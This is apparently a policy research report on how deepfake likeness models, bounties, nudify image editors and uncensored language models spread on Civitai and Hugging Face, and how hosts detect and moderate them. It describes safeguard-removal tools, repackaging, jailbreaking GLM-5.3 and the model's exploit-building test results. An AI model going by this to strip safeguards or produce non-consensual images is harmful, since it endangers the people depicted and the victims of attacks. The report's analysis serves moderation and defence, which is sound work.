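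Makers also receive a share when someone uses their work on the site. Civitai sets aside 25% of the Buzz spent on generating an image. A quarter of that goes to the maker of the base model, and the rest is divided equally among all the models used, including the base model again. If an image costs 16 Buzz and uses one base model and two adapters, the payments are:

- 16 × 25% = 4 Buzz to share out.
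- 1 Buzz goes to the base model's maker first.
- The other 3 Buzz are split three ways, so each adapter's maker gets 1 Buzz, worth a tenth of a cent.

An adapter would have to appear in 1,000 such images to earn its maker a dollar's worth of Buzz.

For a long time, very few makers could turn Buzz into money. Civitai's *Evolving Our Creators Program* describes an early scheme that paid $0.70 per 1,000 Buzz but admitted only about 50 people because the company could not afford more. Its replacement divided a monthly pool of money among qualified paying members in proportion to the Buzz they put in. In Civitai's example, a maker who put in 2% of the Buzz would receive $700 from a $35,000 pool. Everyone else could spend Buzz only on the site.

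Civitai also rewarded makers with attention. Wagner and Cetinic argue that its "celebrity-creator leaderboard", which ranked people who made likeness models, helped make the practice seem normal. Users could also vote for models to appear in the site's image generator. Civitai's contests, which allowed only non-sexual models, were another incentive. 404 Media reports that Civitai introduced them after its competitor Tensor.art did.

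### The bounty market

Bounties let people pay for something nobody had made yet. Civitai introduced them in 2023, and 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reported that many sought likenesses of celebrities and influencers, almost all of them women. At least one sought the likeness of a private person with no significant public presence online.

Ghosh and colleagues conducted the only systematic study of this market. Of the 4,847 bounties, 62% were for a LoRA adapter, and requesters had awarded 84% by the time the data were collected.

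The researchers classed 43% of bounties as adult or graphic because they had at least one example picture rated R or above, which covers partial nudity and graphic violence. They then used a language model to find sexual requests in the text of the remaining bounties, which raised the share to 48%. Adult requests passed half of the weekly total by September 2024 and kept rising. They were most common among video bounties, at 69%.

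Adult bounties paid an average of $6.00 and other bounties $5.30, though a few paid much more. Together they paid out about $27,300 between October 2023 and January 2025. Ghosh and colleagues regard these figures as lower bounds because comments under some bounties suggest that requesters paid additional entrants privately.

Of the 323 requests for real people, 289 targeted women, 31 targeted men, one targeted a non-binary person, and two involved groups or unspecified people. Actors were by far the largest professional group. In three cases the requester claimed to want a model of themselves. In another, other users questioned the request, and the requester replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife. Civitai had no procedure for her to confirm this.

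Only 24 of the 323 requests counted as explicit, which probably understates how many had sexual intent. For requests involving real people, the classification depended on the example pictures, so a requester could supply ordinary photographs and then use the finished adapter to make sexual images.

Civitai displayed a notice on some of these bounties that limited the work to non-sexual images and non-commercial use, and told the person depicted how to request removal. The notice was missing from 10 of the 24 explicit requests (41.7%) and about 43 of the others (14.4%). With so few explicit requests, the underlying rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 25% to 60%. Most of the requests for real people that lacked the notice looked harmless, so a moderator who checked only explicit bounties would have missed them.

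The notice was also a weak measure because a person who did not know about the bounty would never see it. Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some when they wrote their paper.

### Do such small sums drive production?

Payments on Civitai poorly explain why people make most likeness models. Hawkins and colleagues found that the "Celebrity" models together had received almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, or roughly $1,500, an average of about four cents per model and 53 cents per uploader.

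Makers who wanted tips would also have done better with other subjects. In the data from Wei and colleagues, the average likeness model had received 7 Buzz, compared with 45 for other models. Sexual models averaged 70. Tips for likeness models were almost uncorrelated with the number of images people made with them (0.03, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Buzz was only about two months old when they collected this data, so the amounts are low for everyone, but the gap still makes it unlikely that makers chose real people for the tips.

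Bounties cannot account for many of the models either. The number of flagged likeness models grew by about 20,000 between December 2023 and January 2025. Over a slightly longer period, users posted 323 bounties for likenesses of real people. Even if each bounty had attracted ten entries, they would explain only about a sixth of the growth.

Six dollars may still appeal to someone who can train an adapter in 15 minutes. But makers compete for the reward, so some may get nothing. Someone in the early cash-out scheme would also have received only $4.20 for $6 worth of Buzz.

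Payment matters more when the target has no fans. Fans of a famous actor might make a model of her for their own use and then share it. Hardly anyone has a reason to make a model of a stranger's colleague or former partner unless the stranger pays for it. The private person in 404 Media's report is only one documented case, and nearly all the targets that Ghosh and colleagues identified had some public profile. Still, even if a paid market adds few models to the total, it could put a wider range of people at risk.

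Users also appear to respond to rewards worth very little. In April 2024, Civitai began charging Buzz for generating images, which made the currency more useful. The company reports that the number of new creators then rose by 50% and posts by 65%. These figures have no comparison group, and some of the activity came from networks of fake accounts that reacted to posts to collect Buzz. The increase also covers posts of every kind, so it is weak evidence about why someone would choose to make a model of a real person.

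Makers can also earn money outside Civitai. Wang and colleagues found outside links or contact details in the descriptions of 5,405 of the 23,947 models they studied, and 43% of the distinct links led to sites for subscriptions, sales or memberships. One maker who advertised custom training sent customers to a shop with more than 3,000 recorded payments. The largest operation advertised its commission service through 668 models on three hosts. It listed prices for 649 characters and styles and displayed 914 completed orders.

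For makers like these, a free model can serve as an advertisement, and the Buzz it earns on Civitai doesn't matter to them. But the large commission service dealt mainly in pornography and fictional characters. Wang and colleagues do not report how much money likeness models brought in, so the outside trade in these models could be substantial or very small. The prolific 4chan makers whom Cui and colleagues studied hoped to attract paying customers, which suggests at least some trade exists.

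There is more direct evidence that status rewards these makers. Wei and colleagues mapped who followed whom among 214,218 Civitai users. Creators who had shared at least three sexual or likeness models had, at the median, 1.5 times as many followers as other active creators, and more often linked separate parts of the network. Likeness makers had these advantages even though their individual models attracted fewer downloads and favourites. Such models might bring status, but the comparison does not adjust for how much each person had published. Prolific makers are more likely to have shared at least three models of any given kind, and they would probably have more followers whatever they made.

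Some makers care about credit. Wang and colleagues found four who had filled their model descriptions with politically sensitive Chinese phrases. The phrases let the makers trace unauthorised copies through a web search and made strictly moderated hosts more likely to remove those copies. But half of the people who uploaded a "Celebrity" model uploaded only one, so they were probably not seeking a reputation. Many of them may have wanted a model of someone they admired or desired, and shared it because sharing was free and customary.

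No study has asked a representative group of people who make likenesses why they do it, so the case for status and shared interest as motives rests partly on ruling out other explanations. These motives fit the pattern better than on-site payments, which were tiny and went mostly to other kinds of work.

### A small group does much of the work

The 34,439 "Celebrity" models came from 2,804 accounts. One account uploaded 975 of them (2.8%), and 1,397 accounts uploaded one each (about 4% in total). The remaining 1,406 accounts uploaded the other 93%, an average of about 23 models each.

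Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts could slow uploads by banning such users, and these numbers partly support that. Closing each account after its second likeness model would have affected only half of the uploaders, who had posted nearly all the models. Removing just the largest account would have left 97% of the models in place. A host would have had to act against hundreds of accounts, which is still far easier than reviewing more than 30,000 files one at a time.

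The later, wider data show a similar pattern. Of the 7,372 developers Wang and colleagues identified, 14 had each published more than 100 openly harmful models, and together they accounted for at least 6% of the total.

Requests were less concentrated. The most active fifth of requesters posted about 56% of the bounties for real people, compared with 53% of non-adult bounties and 49% of adult ones. Ghosh and colleagues measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone posts equally and 1 when one person posts everything. It was 0.45 for bounties seeking real people, 0.41 for non-adult bounties and 0.37 for adult ones. These differences are too small to identify people who want models of real people by how many bounties they post. A host could review accounts with repeated requests first, but the less active four fifths of requesters posted about 44% of the bounties for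 real people.

Enforcement that starts with the busiest accounts or the most downloaded files also tends to protect famous people first. A model of a private person may have one uploader and a few downloads, all by people who know her, so it would rank near the bottom of any list sorted by activity. It could still harm her more than a model downloaded by thousands of strangers harms the actor it depicts. Hosts therefore need a quick way for individuals to report a model, whatever they do about prolific uploaders.

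A banned uploader can open another account, and the files may survive elsewhere, but the new account starts without followers, tips or a leaderboard position. A ban is therefore a greater loss to people who care about their standing. The host can also withdraw these rewards without deleting anything. Civitai tried this shortly before its full ban on real people's likenesses. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports that the company stopped people earning money from such content and made it harder to find.

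Makers who sell their work elsewhere have less to lose from such measures, but they still need to tell customers where to pay. Two shared documents connected 98.5% of the models in the large commission operation. Wang and colleagues recommend that hosts investigate links and payment channels that recur across harmful models, which could reveal that one seller runs several accounts.

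## Do language models and voice clones spread in the same way?

Hobbyists spread altered language models in much the same way as image models. They start from a company's open-weight release, share variants on a host and help newcomers use them. Image hobbyists usually teach a model to draw a face or a type of scene that it could not draw well before, whereas makers of uncensored language models mostly remove the safeguards that make a model refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can do.

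### How many uncensored models are there?

In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards, about 0.2% of the 2.9 million models on the site. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported the count that November in the AI newsletter Transformer. The count depends on uploaders' labels, so it leaves out any uncensored model without such a tag.

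Academic counts are mostly higher. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, started with 1,218 models they had already labelled as uncensored. They mapped which models and training datasets derived from which others, then used machine learning to infer which of the remaining models were uncensored. This gave 11,598 uncensored models out of 17,104. A random 84 of these all proved uncensored when tested, but with a sample that small the true error rate could still be as high as 4%.

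Lin and colleagues also found that 25 of the models had more than a million downloads each, and one, Mistral 7B, had over 19 million. Mistral 7B is an ordinary base model that never had safeguards to remove, but Lin and colleagues count any model without proper safeguards as uncensored. Their download figures are therefore weak evidence of demand for models that hobbyists have altered.

Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, a report from the security firm 10a Labs, separated original work from copies. They searched Hugging Face for repositories published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and found 12,360 connected with removing safeguards. Only 3,471 were original uncensored models, while 8,164 were compressed copies and the rest were blends of several models or training datasets. A language model sorted the repositories, and nobody checked its accuracy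 by hand.

Garcia and colleagues also summarise a 2025 study in which Sokhansanj examined 8,608 uncensored models and found that they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. Many models labelled uncensored therefore still refuse some requests.

The totals differ largely because the researchers counted different things. The number of distinct models that someone deliberately altered was probably in the low thousands in early 2026, and most of the other files were copies.

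### Makers and repackagers

As with likeness models, many people contribute once and a few contribute a great deal. Garcia and colleagues identified at least 1,055 makers of uncensored models, 61% of whom had published only one. 22 accounts had produced 31% of the originals.

Copying language models is a more specialised job than copying image models. A repackager compresses a model by storing its weights less precisely, so it fits on an ordinary computer. At four bits per weight, for example, a model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes. Unlike a LoRA adapter, the result is a complete model.

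Three accounts produced 52% of the compressed copies. The most active one had published 2,905 and took public requests, which had generated about 3,000 discussions. Only 24% of the model makers also repackaged models. Repackagers can take whatever the makers have published, and Garcia and colleagues saw no sign that the two groups coordinated.

On average, each original had 2.4 compressed copies, but one maker's 192 originals had roughly 1,800 of the copies. Without that maker, the average falls to about 1.9. Copies also spread beyond Hugging Face. Lin and colleagues found that 33% of the uncensored models they had identified on Hugging Face were also on at least one of five other hosting platforms.

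Garcia and colleagues conclude that deleting an original model does little to reduce its availability, and that changes affecting a few large repackagers would matter more. Since they collected their data, the second-largest repackager's account, with 936 compressed copies, has disappeared from Hugging Face. They write that these models persist elsewhere as further copies, but they don't say how many survive. A count would have helped test their argument, because the account's disappearance affected the part of the supply chain they consider most vulnerable.

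Production rose sharply after a programmer released a tool in late 2025 that removed safeguards automatically. Makers had published about 89 originals a month over the previous 22 months. In the next four and a half months they published about 338 a month, and the number of makers grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

General growth at Hugging Face does not explain this. The site had about 2 million models when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) appeared that August, and 2.9 million the following July. It grew by roughly 80,000 models a month, no faster than in the year before. The tool seems to have let people with less expertise make uncensored models, as DreamBooth did for likenesses.

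More models did not immediately lead to more applications. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 projects on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model. New projects rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025, and the acceleration began before the tool came out. The researchers link the acceleration to Ollama, a program with its own model library that makes it easy to run a language model at home. The instructions for 43% of the projects mentioned Ollama, while 14% mentioned downloading directly from Hugging Face. Better base models could also explain the timing, but nudify apps followed a similar course, reaching a large audience only after someone packaged the models in a simple interface.

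General chatbots made up 37% of the projects, while security tools and document-processing software each made up 16%. The automated classification put 411 projects (25%) in a category for openly malicious purposes such as hacking and fraud, and labelled the rest ambiguous. Only nine projects were dedicated malware generators.

Experienced users teach newcomers about language models too. Lin and colleagues studied three underground forums and found 32 listings about uncensored models, mostly for erotic role-play, writing malicious code and hacking. Some users gave detailed instructions for building cheap substitutes for the criminal chatbots that others sell.

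The money is also more obvious in finished services than in the models themselves. One erotic chat service reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Another company commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist and charged customers to use it. Community members then made 73 repackaged versions of it, so a commercial product ended up being shared for free alongside the hobbyists' own work.

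### GPT-4chan

The dispute over Yannic Kilcher's GPT-4chan in June 2022 was an early test of how Hugging Face would treat a deliberately offensive language model. Kilcher had built it from GPT-J, an open-weight model, and used bots running it to write more than 30,000 posts on 4chan within a few days.

Part of the argument took place on the model's page, in a thread called *Decision to Post*, which the user KCramer opened. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, a doctor and safety researcher, wanted Hugging Face to make applicants describe their project and sign an agreement before they could access the model, as medical researchers do with sensitive data. Kilcher asked for a concrete example of harm that people could not have caused with existing models.

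Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, replied that the company disapproved of the bot experiment but had decided, after much internal debate, to keep the file without the demo. He thought the model could help researchers study the effects of such training data. Other users objected that people could still download the model and automate harassment.

Hugging Face then rushed out a feature for setting conditions on access and applied it to GPT-4chan. The company soon disabled access completely. The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, reports that people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times by then. Several people had also posted copies elsewhere and shared links on Twitter, Reddit and other sites. One user in the thread offered a copy to someone who could no longer load the original.

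Hugging Face's decision therefore came too late to take the model out of circulation. But the company no longer offered the file on its popular site, so later visitors had to look for a copy elsewhere, and nobody measured how many gave up.

Kilcher was right that someone else could have built a similar bot from GPT-J. The Gradient argues in response that he had saved them the training, published code for running the model on a server and drawn much attention to the idea. His critics still could not name anyone harmed by a stranger's use of the downloaded model. The notice that replaced the model listed forbidden uses, such as hate speech and harassment, but did not explain what kind of model Hugging Face would refuse to host.

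### The removal in October 2026

Hugging Face's content policy now prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. Lin and colleagues treat uploading an uncensored model as a breach. Stokel-Walker reads the policy more narrowly, pointing out that someone who removes a model's safeguards has not necessarily designed it for an attack.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an altered version of GLM-5.3, a powerful open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The uploader had marketed the altered version for offensive cyber operations. Another altered GLM-5.3 from the same account was still available in November to users who accepted certain conditions. According to the uploader, it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests.

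If Hugging Face meant to ban models openly advertised for attacks, it did so inconsistently. Stokel-Walker found several other models whose descriptions promoted them for offensive security work. The makers of one claimed to have tested it by generating working ransomware and keyloggers (programs that secretly record what a person types). Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the others. Perhaps nobody had reported the others, since Lin and colleagues write that the company acts only after users complain.

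A policy based on a model's declared purpose has the same loophole as Civitai's old rule on likeness models. An uploader can leave the word "offensive" out of the description without changing which questions the model will answer.

### What GLM-5.3 can do

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but at first withheld the weights, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the company wanted to strengthen its protections first. The weights appeared on Hugging Face two weeks later.

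*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports tests by Anthropic, a rival developer, of how well the model could build exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to attack a system. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the detailed results. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12%. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release because of its hacking ability, succeeded in 56.

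An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently had a 12% chance of producing a working exploit, ten attempts would produce at least one about 73% of the time. But some flaws are probably much harder to exploit than others, and repeated attempts would help less with those. Known flaws usually have fixes, so these exploits mainly endanger people who have not updated their browsers.

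In another part of the study, a researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of human attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In a separate test of 100 tasks that required taking full control of a program, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 4% and Mythos Preview in 6%. Z.ai's previous model, GLM-5.2, had scored zero.

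Anthropic has a commercial interest in making an open-weight competitor look dangerous, but other testers also found that GLM-5.3 had strong hacking abilities. Fasano and colleagues cite an assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that ranked it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that in tests by the security firm Irregular, the model completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result the firm had recorded for an openly available model.

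There is much less public evidence of real damage. *GLM-5.3* (Blanco, 2026) cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that more than a month after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open-weight models. It is a fair point against claims of immediate disaster, but a month is a short time, and victims may never learn which model their attacker used.

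### Is an unrestricted model an attack tool?

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who developed the tool released in late 2025, told Stokel-Walker that removing safeguards only "turns a model into an answering machine". Someone might want such a model for fiction, research or testing their own systems, and the file is the same whatever they use it for.

Security teams also have good reason to run models themselves. After a break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, the company ran GLM-5.2 on its own computers to analyse the attackers' malware, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026). In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), Hugging Face advised other defenders to have a capable model ready before an incident. A hosted service might refuse their requests because they resemble an attacker's, and using one would mean sending it stolen credentials and other sensitive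 data. The company added that this was not an argument against safeguards on hosted services. GLM-5.2 is a standard release, so the episode supports keeping open weights available more directly than it supports hosting thousands of altered versions.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove safeguards themselves, but he distinguishes that from offering everyone models with the safeguards already removed on a mass scale. He calls the supply of these models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Andrew Arditi, whose research helped make it possible to remove the safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that he felt "a bit torn".

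How much the gap matters depends on the user and the model. Vonk estimates that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards costs about $1,200, which would hardly stop an organised criminal group but might discourage a curious teenager. Production jumped after Weidmann's tool appeared, which also suggests that the need for expertise had been holding people back. Using the tool still takes some work, which people can avoid by downloading a ready-made model.

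Deleting the altered versions of GLM-5.3, though, would hinder misuse less than it might seem. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the original model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. A security consultant told Axios that hackers on Russian-language forums had already been discussing how easily they could do the same with GLM-5.2 (*China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*, 2026). As long as Hugging Face offers the original, it is a reasonable substitute for anyone who cannot find an uncensored copy.

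Hardware is a bigger obstacle for many hobbyists. Cornelißen reports that the language model GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, about nine times the 24 gigabytes that the video model Wan 2.1 requires. Hobbyists could rent computers with enough memory, but that costs money and leaves a record with the provider.

### What differs from images

A likeness model depicts someone who can recognise herself and ask a host to remove it. An uncensored language model usually depicts no one who could do this. The people it might help to harm are unknown when the uploader publishes it, and someone whose files an attacker has stolen has no obvious reason to complain to Hugging Face. Researchers and journalists have to raise the alarm instead, as they did with GPT-4chan, and a host can ask them for proof of harm that they cannot collect. A cloned voice is closer to a likeness model because it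 belongs to an identifiable person who could object.

Uncensored language models also have a wider range of lawful uses. A host loses very little of value by banning sexual likeness models made without consent, but banning every uncensored language model would also affect security teams, novelists and people who study how models fail. Hosts could judge each model by its purpose, but Hugging Face's uneven decisions in October show how hard that is when attackers and defenders can use the same file.

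The harm from an uncensored language model also depends much more on the base model. Image hobbyists gave Stable Diffusion abilities it lacked, such as drawing a particular private person, but removing a language model's refusals does not teach it to hack. GLM-5.2 completed none of the 100 tasks that required full control of a program, and an uncensored copy would presumably have done little better. That ability came when Z.ai released a stronger model.

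Developers of open-weight models largely determine when dangerous abilities become available to hobbyists. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for the research group Epoch AI, measures how far GLM-5.3 trails the best closed models. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. This lag is roughly how long defenders have to prepare after a new hacking ability first appears in a closed model.

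The number of uncensored models is therefore a poor guide to the danger they pose. Garcia and colleagues found that 41% of the repositories in their data held models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Thousands of these may be less useful to a serious attacker than one altered copy of GLM-5.3. A host worried about cyberattacks would therefore do better to start with variants of the strongest base models than with the most prolific uploaders.

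## How do hosts find harmful models, and how well do they enforce their own rules?

A model file is a long list of numbers, so a moderator can't check it by looking at it, as they usually can with a photograph. They must either run the model or trust the uploader's description. Gorwa and Veale argue that models are hard to govern because they are both content and tools. A generative model can memorise and reproduce parts of its training material, so the file may in effect contain something unlawful. People can also use a model for purposes its maker never considered.

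The second problem is harder for a host because the answer depends on who is using the model. A clothing shop might use an image editor to change the colour of a jacket in a photograph, and someone else might use the same editor to make the person wearing it appear nude. When Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan in 2022, one user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale accept the description but think it also means a model can do more harm than a single image. An image may distress the people who see it, but someone can connect a generative model to an automated system that keeps producing and posting such images.

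### What a host can check

Names, descriptions and tags are the easiest evidence to check, since a computer can search millions of listings quickly. Hawkins and colleagues found likeness models this way without generating any images. The method works when uploaders state what a model is for, but they can learn to stop doing so. Benjamin Shultz of the American Sunlight Project told WIRED in July 2026 that dozens of models on Hugging Face still named real people. He thought the uploaders had become more careful about revealing a sexual purpose, which was now "more implied than overt".

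Word searches also pick up harmless models. Kamachee and colleagues found their 29,000 suggestively named models by searching Civitai and Hugging Face for seven terms, including "realistic" and "girl". They limited the Civitai search to generators of adult content, but the Hugging Face search covered all image and video generators, so its results probably contain more false matches. They left out Tensor.art because it actively moderates such material. The 29,000 models, most of them on Civitai, are best treated as candidates for inspection.

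A host can scan a model's example images with ordinary nudity-detection software. These images show at least one thing the model can do, but the uploader chooses them. Shultz described sample pictures of celebrities with bare shoulders or in skimpy tops, which such software might well not flag. He suspected that uploaders avoided more explicit images because they expected those to attract moderators.

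User reports can provide information that no scan can, such as a woman's statement that a model depicts her without her consent. But someone has to find the model first, and a private person has little reason to search a model host for her own face. Reports work even less well against tools that edit photographs. If a woman receives a fake nude of herself, she can't tell from the picture which Space produced it, so she doesn't know what to report.

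Known-file matching detects repeat uploads of models that a host has already judged harmful. The host calculates a hash, a short code derived from a file's exact contents, and blocks any later upload with the same hash. The check takes very little computation, and false matches are extremely rare. However, it cannot recognise a new model or an altered copy of a known one, because any change to a file gives it a different hash.

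Hosts would also have to share their hash lists to stop files that other hosts have banned. In 2025, users uploaded to Hugging Face roughly 5,000 likeness models that Civitai had removed. A 404 Media reporter found the copies by looking up researchers' records of the originals. Hugging Face could have run a similar comparison itself, and more easily, if Civitai had given it the hashes.

A host can also compare the weights themselves, because a light edit changes the file's hash but leaves most of the weights close to their old values. For a LoRA adapter, the host should compare the product BA, because different pairs of B and A can produce the same product and therefore have the same effect on the base model.

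Recognising a new harmful model from its weights is harder. A host could train a classifier on adapters that people have already labelled, in the hope that those made for sexual content share some pattern. The host would need new labelled examples whenever hobbyists adopted a base model with a different structure, as they did with Flux. Even a good classifier could not detect whether the person depicted had consented.

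For language models, a host could instead trace which earlier models a file was built from, as Lin and colleagues did to identify uncensored ones. This works only if uploaders declare what they built on or researchers can work it out.

The most direct check is to run the model and examine its output, which can expose a harmful model with an innocent name. But this takes computing power, and the tester has to use the right prompt. An adapter may work fully only when the prompt includes a label its maker chose, and the tester also has to pair it with a suitable base model. A clean result therefore does not prove that a model is harmless. When testing for CSAM, generating the output may itself be illegal.

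Any automatic check will make mistakes, and when harmful models are rare, most of the flagged models may be harmless. Hugging Face has recently grown by about 80,000 models a month. Suppose that 1% of them are harmful, and that a test catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest:

- The test flags 720 of the 800 harmful models.
- It also flags 1,584 of the 79,200 harmless ones.
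- Of the 2,304 flagged models, 69% are harmless.

These rates are invented, but they show why a host shouldn't delete everything a scanner flags. The scanner would still be very useful for choosing which models people should review, because moderators would have about 77 to check each day instead of nearly 2,700.

### Warnings, access conditions, removals and bans

Once a host has found a harmful model, the mildest response is a warning. Hugging Face shows a pop-up on any repository tagged as "not for all audiences". Visitors can click "View Content" to get past it, or turn it off permanently in their account settings. The pop-up helps people who don't want to see sexual material, but it does little to keep out teenagers and nothing for people whose likenesses are in the models. Such labels can also make tools easier to find. When Bouchaud and Semenzin searched Hugging Face for Spaces tagged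 as unsuitable for work, the results included tools for undressing people in photographs.

Access conditions, or gates, require visitors to take a step such as identifying themselves or agreeing to terms before they can download a file. They discourage casual users and may leave a record of who has the model. On Hugging Face, uploaders normally set these conditions and decide who meets them, so a gate is only as strict as the uploader wants. Gates also hide models from outsiders who might report them. Bouchaud and Semenzin's audit excluded private and gated Spaces, so its figures would miss any use of undressing tools there.

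Some developers license their models on terms that forbid certain uses. Gorwa and Veale regard moderation through licences as creative but perhaps unsustainable. A licence gives a host a reason to act against a variant that breaks its terms, but someone still has to notice the breach.

Hugging Face can also remove content or disable access to it, and suspend or close accounts, according to ConductAtlas, a service that archives companies' policies. Users who disagree can complain to the company or to a certified outside dispute-settlement body. Appeals matter because moderators will sometimes take down a lawful model by mistake.

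People who downloaded a model keep it after the host deletes its page, but closing a Space immediately ends its visitors' access, since they usually have only the images it made. Someone else can set up a replacement because the code of a public Space is generally visible, but the host can close it under the same rule.

### What Hugging Face's policy covers

When GPT-4chan appeared in 2022, Hugging Face had no content policy that fit the model and no structured moderation department. Its current policy, as archived by ConductAtlas, prohibits sexual content "used for harassment, bullying, or created without explicit consent" and all sexual content involving minors. The company explains in *Announcing our new Community Policy* that it based the rules on consent, both to what users see and to how the site represents people.

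These rules are easiest to apply to pictures, which either are or aren't sexual images made without consent. They are harder to apply to tools, because a likeness model may contain no sexual images and a general image editor depicts nobody until a visitor uploads a photograph. GitHub has a rule that fits tools better, banning any project that is made for creating NCII with AI or that encourages or even hints at doing so. GitHub's moderators consider the whole context, including how the developer has configured and marketed the project.

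Hugging Face could reach much the same result under its own policy. A further clause, also archived by ConductAtlas, lets the company moderate other types of content as machine learning changes, with consent as "a core value". The company can therefore remove a model built to undress people, even if the policy never mentions such models. But neither host's rule clearly covers a general-purpose image editor whose developer neither encouraged abuse nor tried to prevent it.

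Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, was concerned about nudify models on Hugging Face because it had seen people use such models against schoolchildren. In November 2025, it announced that Hugging Face had changed its terms so that account holders must take steps to minimise the risk that others will use their uploads to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. If Hugging Face learns of a breach, through a user's report or its own work, it must enforce the terms or face possible action from the regulator.

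This duty depends on risk instead of the uploader's stated purpose, so it can apply to a general image editor. It does not cover sexual images of adults, but an editor that will undress anyone in a photograph will probably undress a child too, and a developer who publishes one without any filter would struggle to name any steps they took to meet the duty. On that reading, Hugging Face already has grounds to require safeguards on many Spaces, and a filter that protected children would often protect adults too.

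### The AI Forensics audit

Bouchaud and Semenzin's July 2026 audit is the most detailed outside check of how these rules work in practice. They first looked for safeguards in the code of popular Spaces. On 25 June 2026 they collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces in each of 14 categories, then had the language model GLM-5.2 read the source code of those that produced images or video. The Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress later reported that nearly 500 Spaces had been reviewed.

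Only 3% of the Spaces, or about 15, had code that checked the output. Most of those used the explicit-image filter that comes with Stable Diffusion. None of the Spaces checked the user's written request or uploaded picture. Visitors to a Space can't turn the filter off, because it runs on a computer they don't control. So although the filter failed for downloaded models, it could work quite well on Spaces if the people who set them up used it.

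The 3% figure is somewhat uncertain because a language model can misread code. The code also might not show a filter that runs elsewhere, such as at an outside company to which a Space sends its requests. And a missing filter matters much less if the underlying model cannot make explicit images.

The researchers therefore tested nine models behind the image-editing Spaces that Hugging Face ranked highest by default. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a clothed woman and a plain six-word instruction to undress her, with no attempt to get around safeguards. Seven of the nine complied with the request. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) points out that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse this kind of request. According to WIRED, most of the nine were described as general image editors, so a moderator who searched for words such as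 "nudify" would have missed them.

Nine models and one picture are not enough to estimate how many of Hugging Face's image editors would do this. But these were among the first editors a visitor would find, and the result does not depend on how a classifier labels code.

The researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces to see what people asked for. They didn't advertise the Spaces for sexual use, and they told visitors not to submit personal information or pictures they had no right to use. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of an image. In a week they received 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. The table converts the published percentages into approximate counts.

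| Requests | Reported share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| All distinct submissions | | 1,081 |
| Sexual | 73% of all submissions | 789 |
| Seeking to undress or sexualise the person pictured | 83% of sexual requests | 655 |
| Of these, showing a woman | 95% | 622 |
| Targeting an apparent minor | 6.7% of sexual requests | 53 |
| Showing a recognisable public figure | 3.6% of all submissions | 39 |

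A later technical note, *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), gives a different figure for minors, "up to 4.5%". The figures differ mostly because the 6.7% is a share of the sexual requests, while the 4.5% appears to be a share of all submissions. Since 73% of the submissions were sexual, 6.7% of those is 4.9% of the total. The remaining gap of about four requests is too large to be rounding, and the note gives no reason for it. The researchers may have reclassified a few pictures. Either way, the Spaces received about 50 requests for sexual images of apparent children in one week.

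Google's Gemma 4, a vision-language model, sorted the requests so that the researchers had to look at less of the material. They checked some of its decisions by hand but do not report how often it was wrong. Judging age from a photograph is particularly difficult, so the figure for minors is probably less reliable than the 73%. Even if one in five of the requests that Gemma labelled sexual were not, and it missed none that were, 58% of all requests would still be sexual.

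The percentages also count requests rather than people. The researchers stored no accounts or device details, so they can't tell whether 700 people each made one sexual request or 70 people each made ten. Every visitor received an error message, and some probably reworded their request and resubmitted it, which would count as a new request. The researchers also don't know how many of the pictures showed real people, since some may have been AI-generated.

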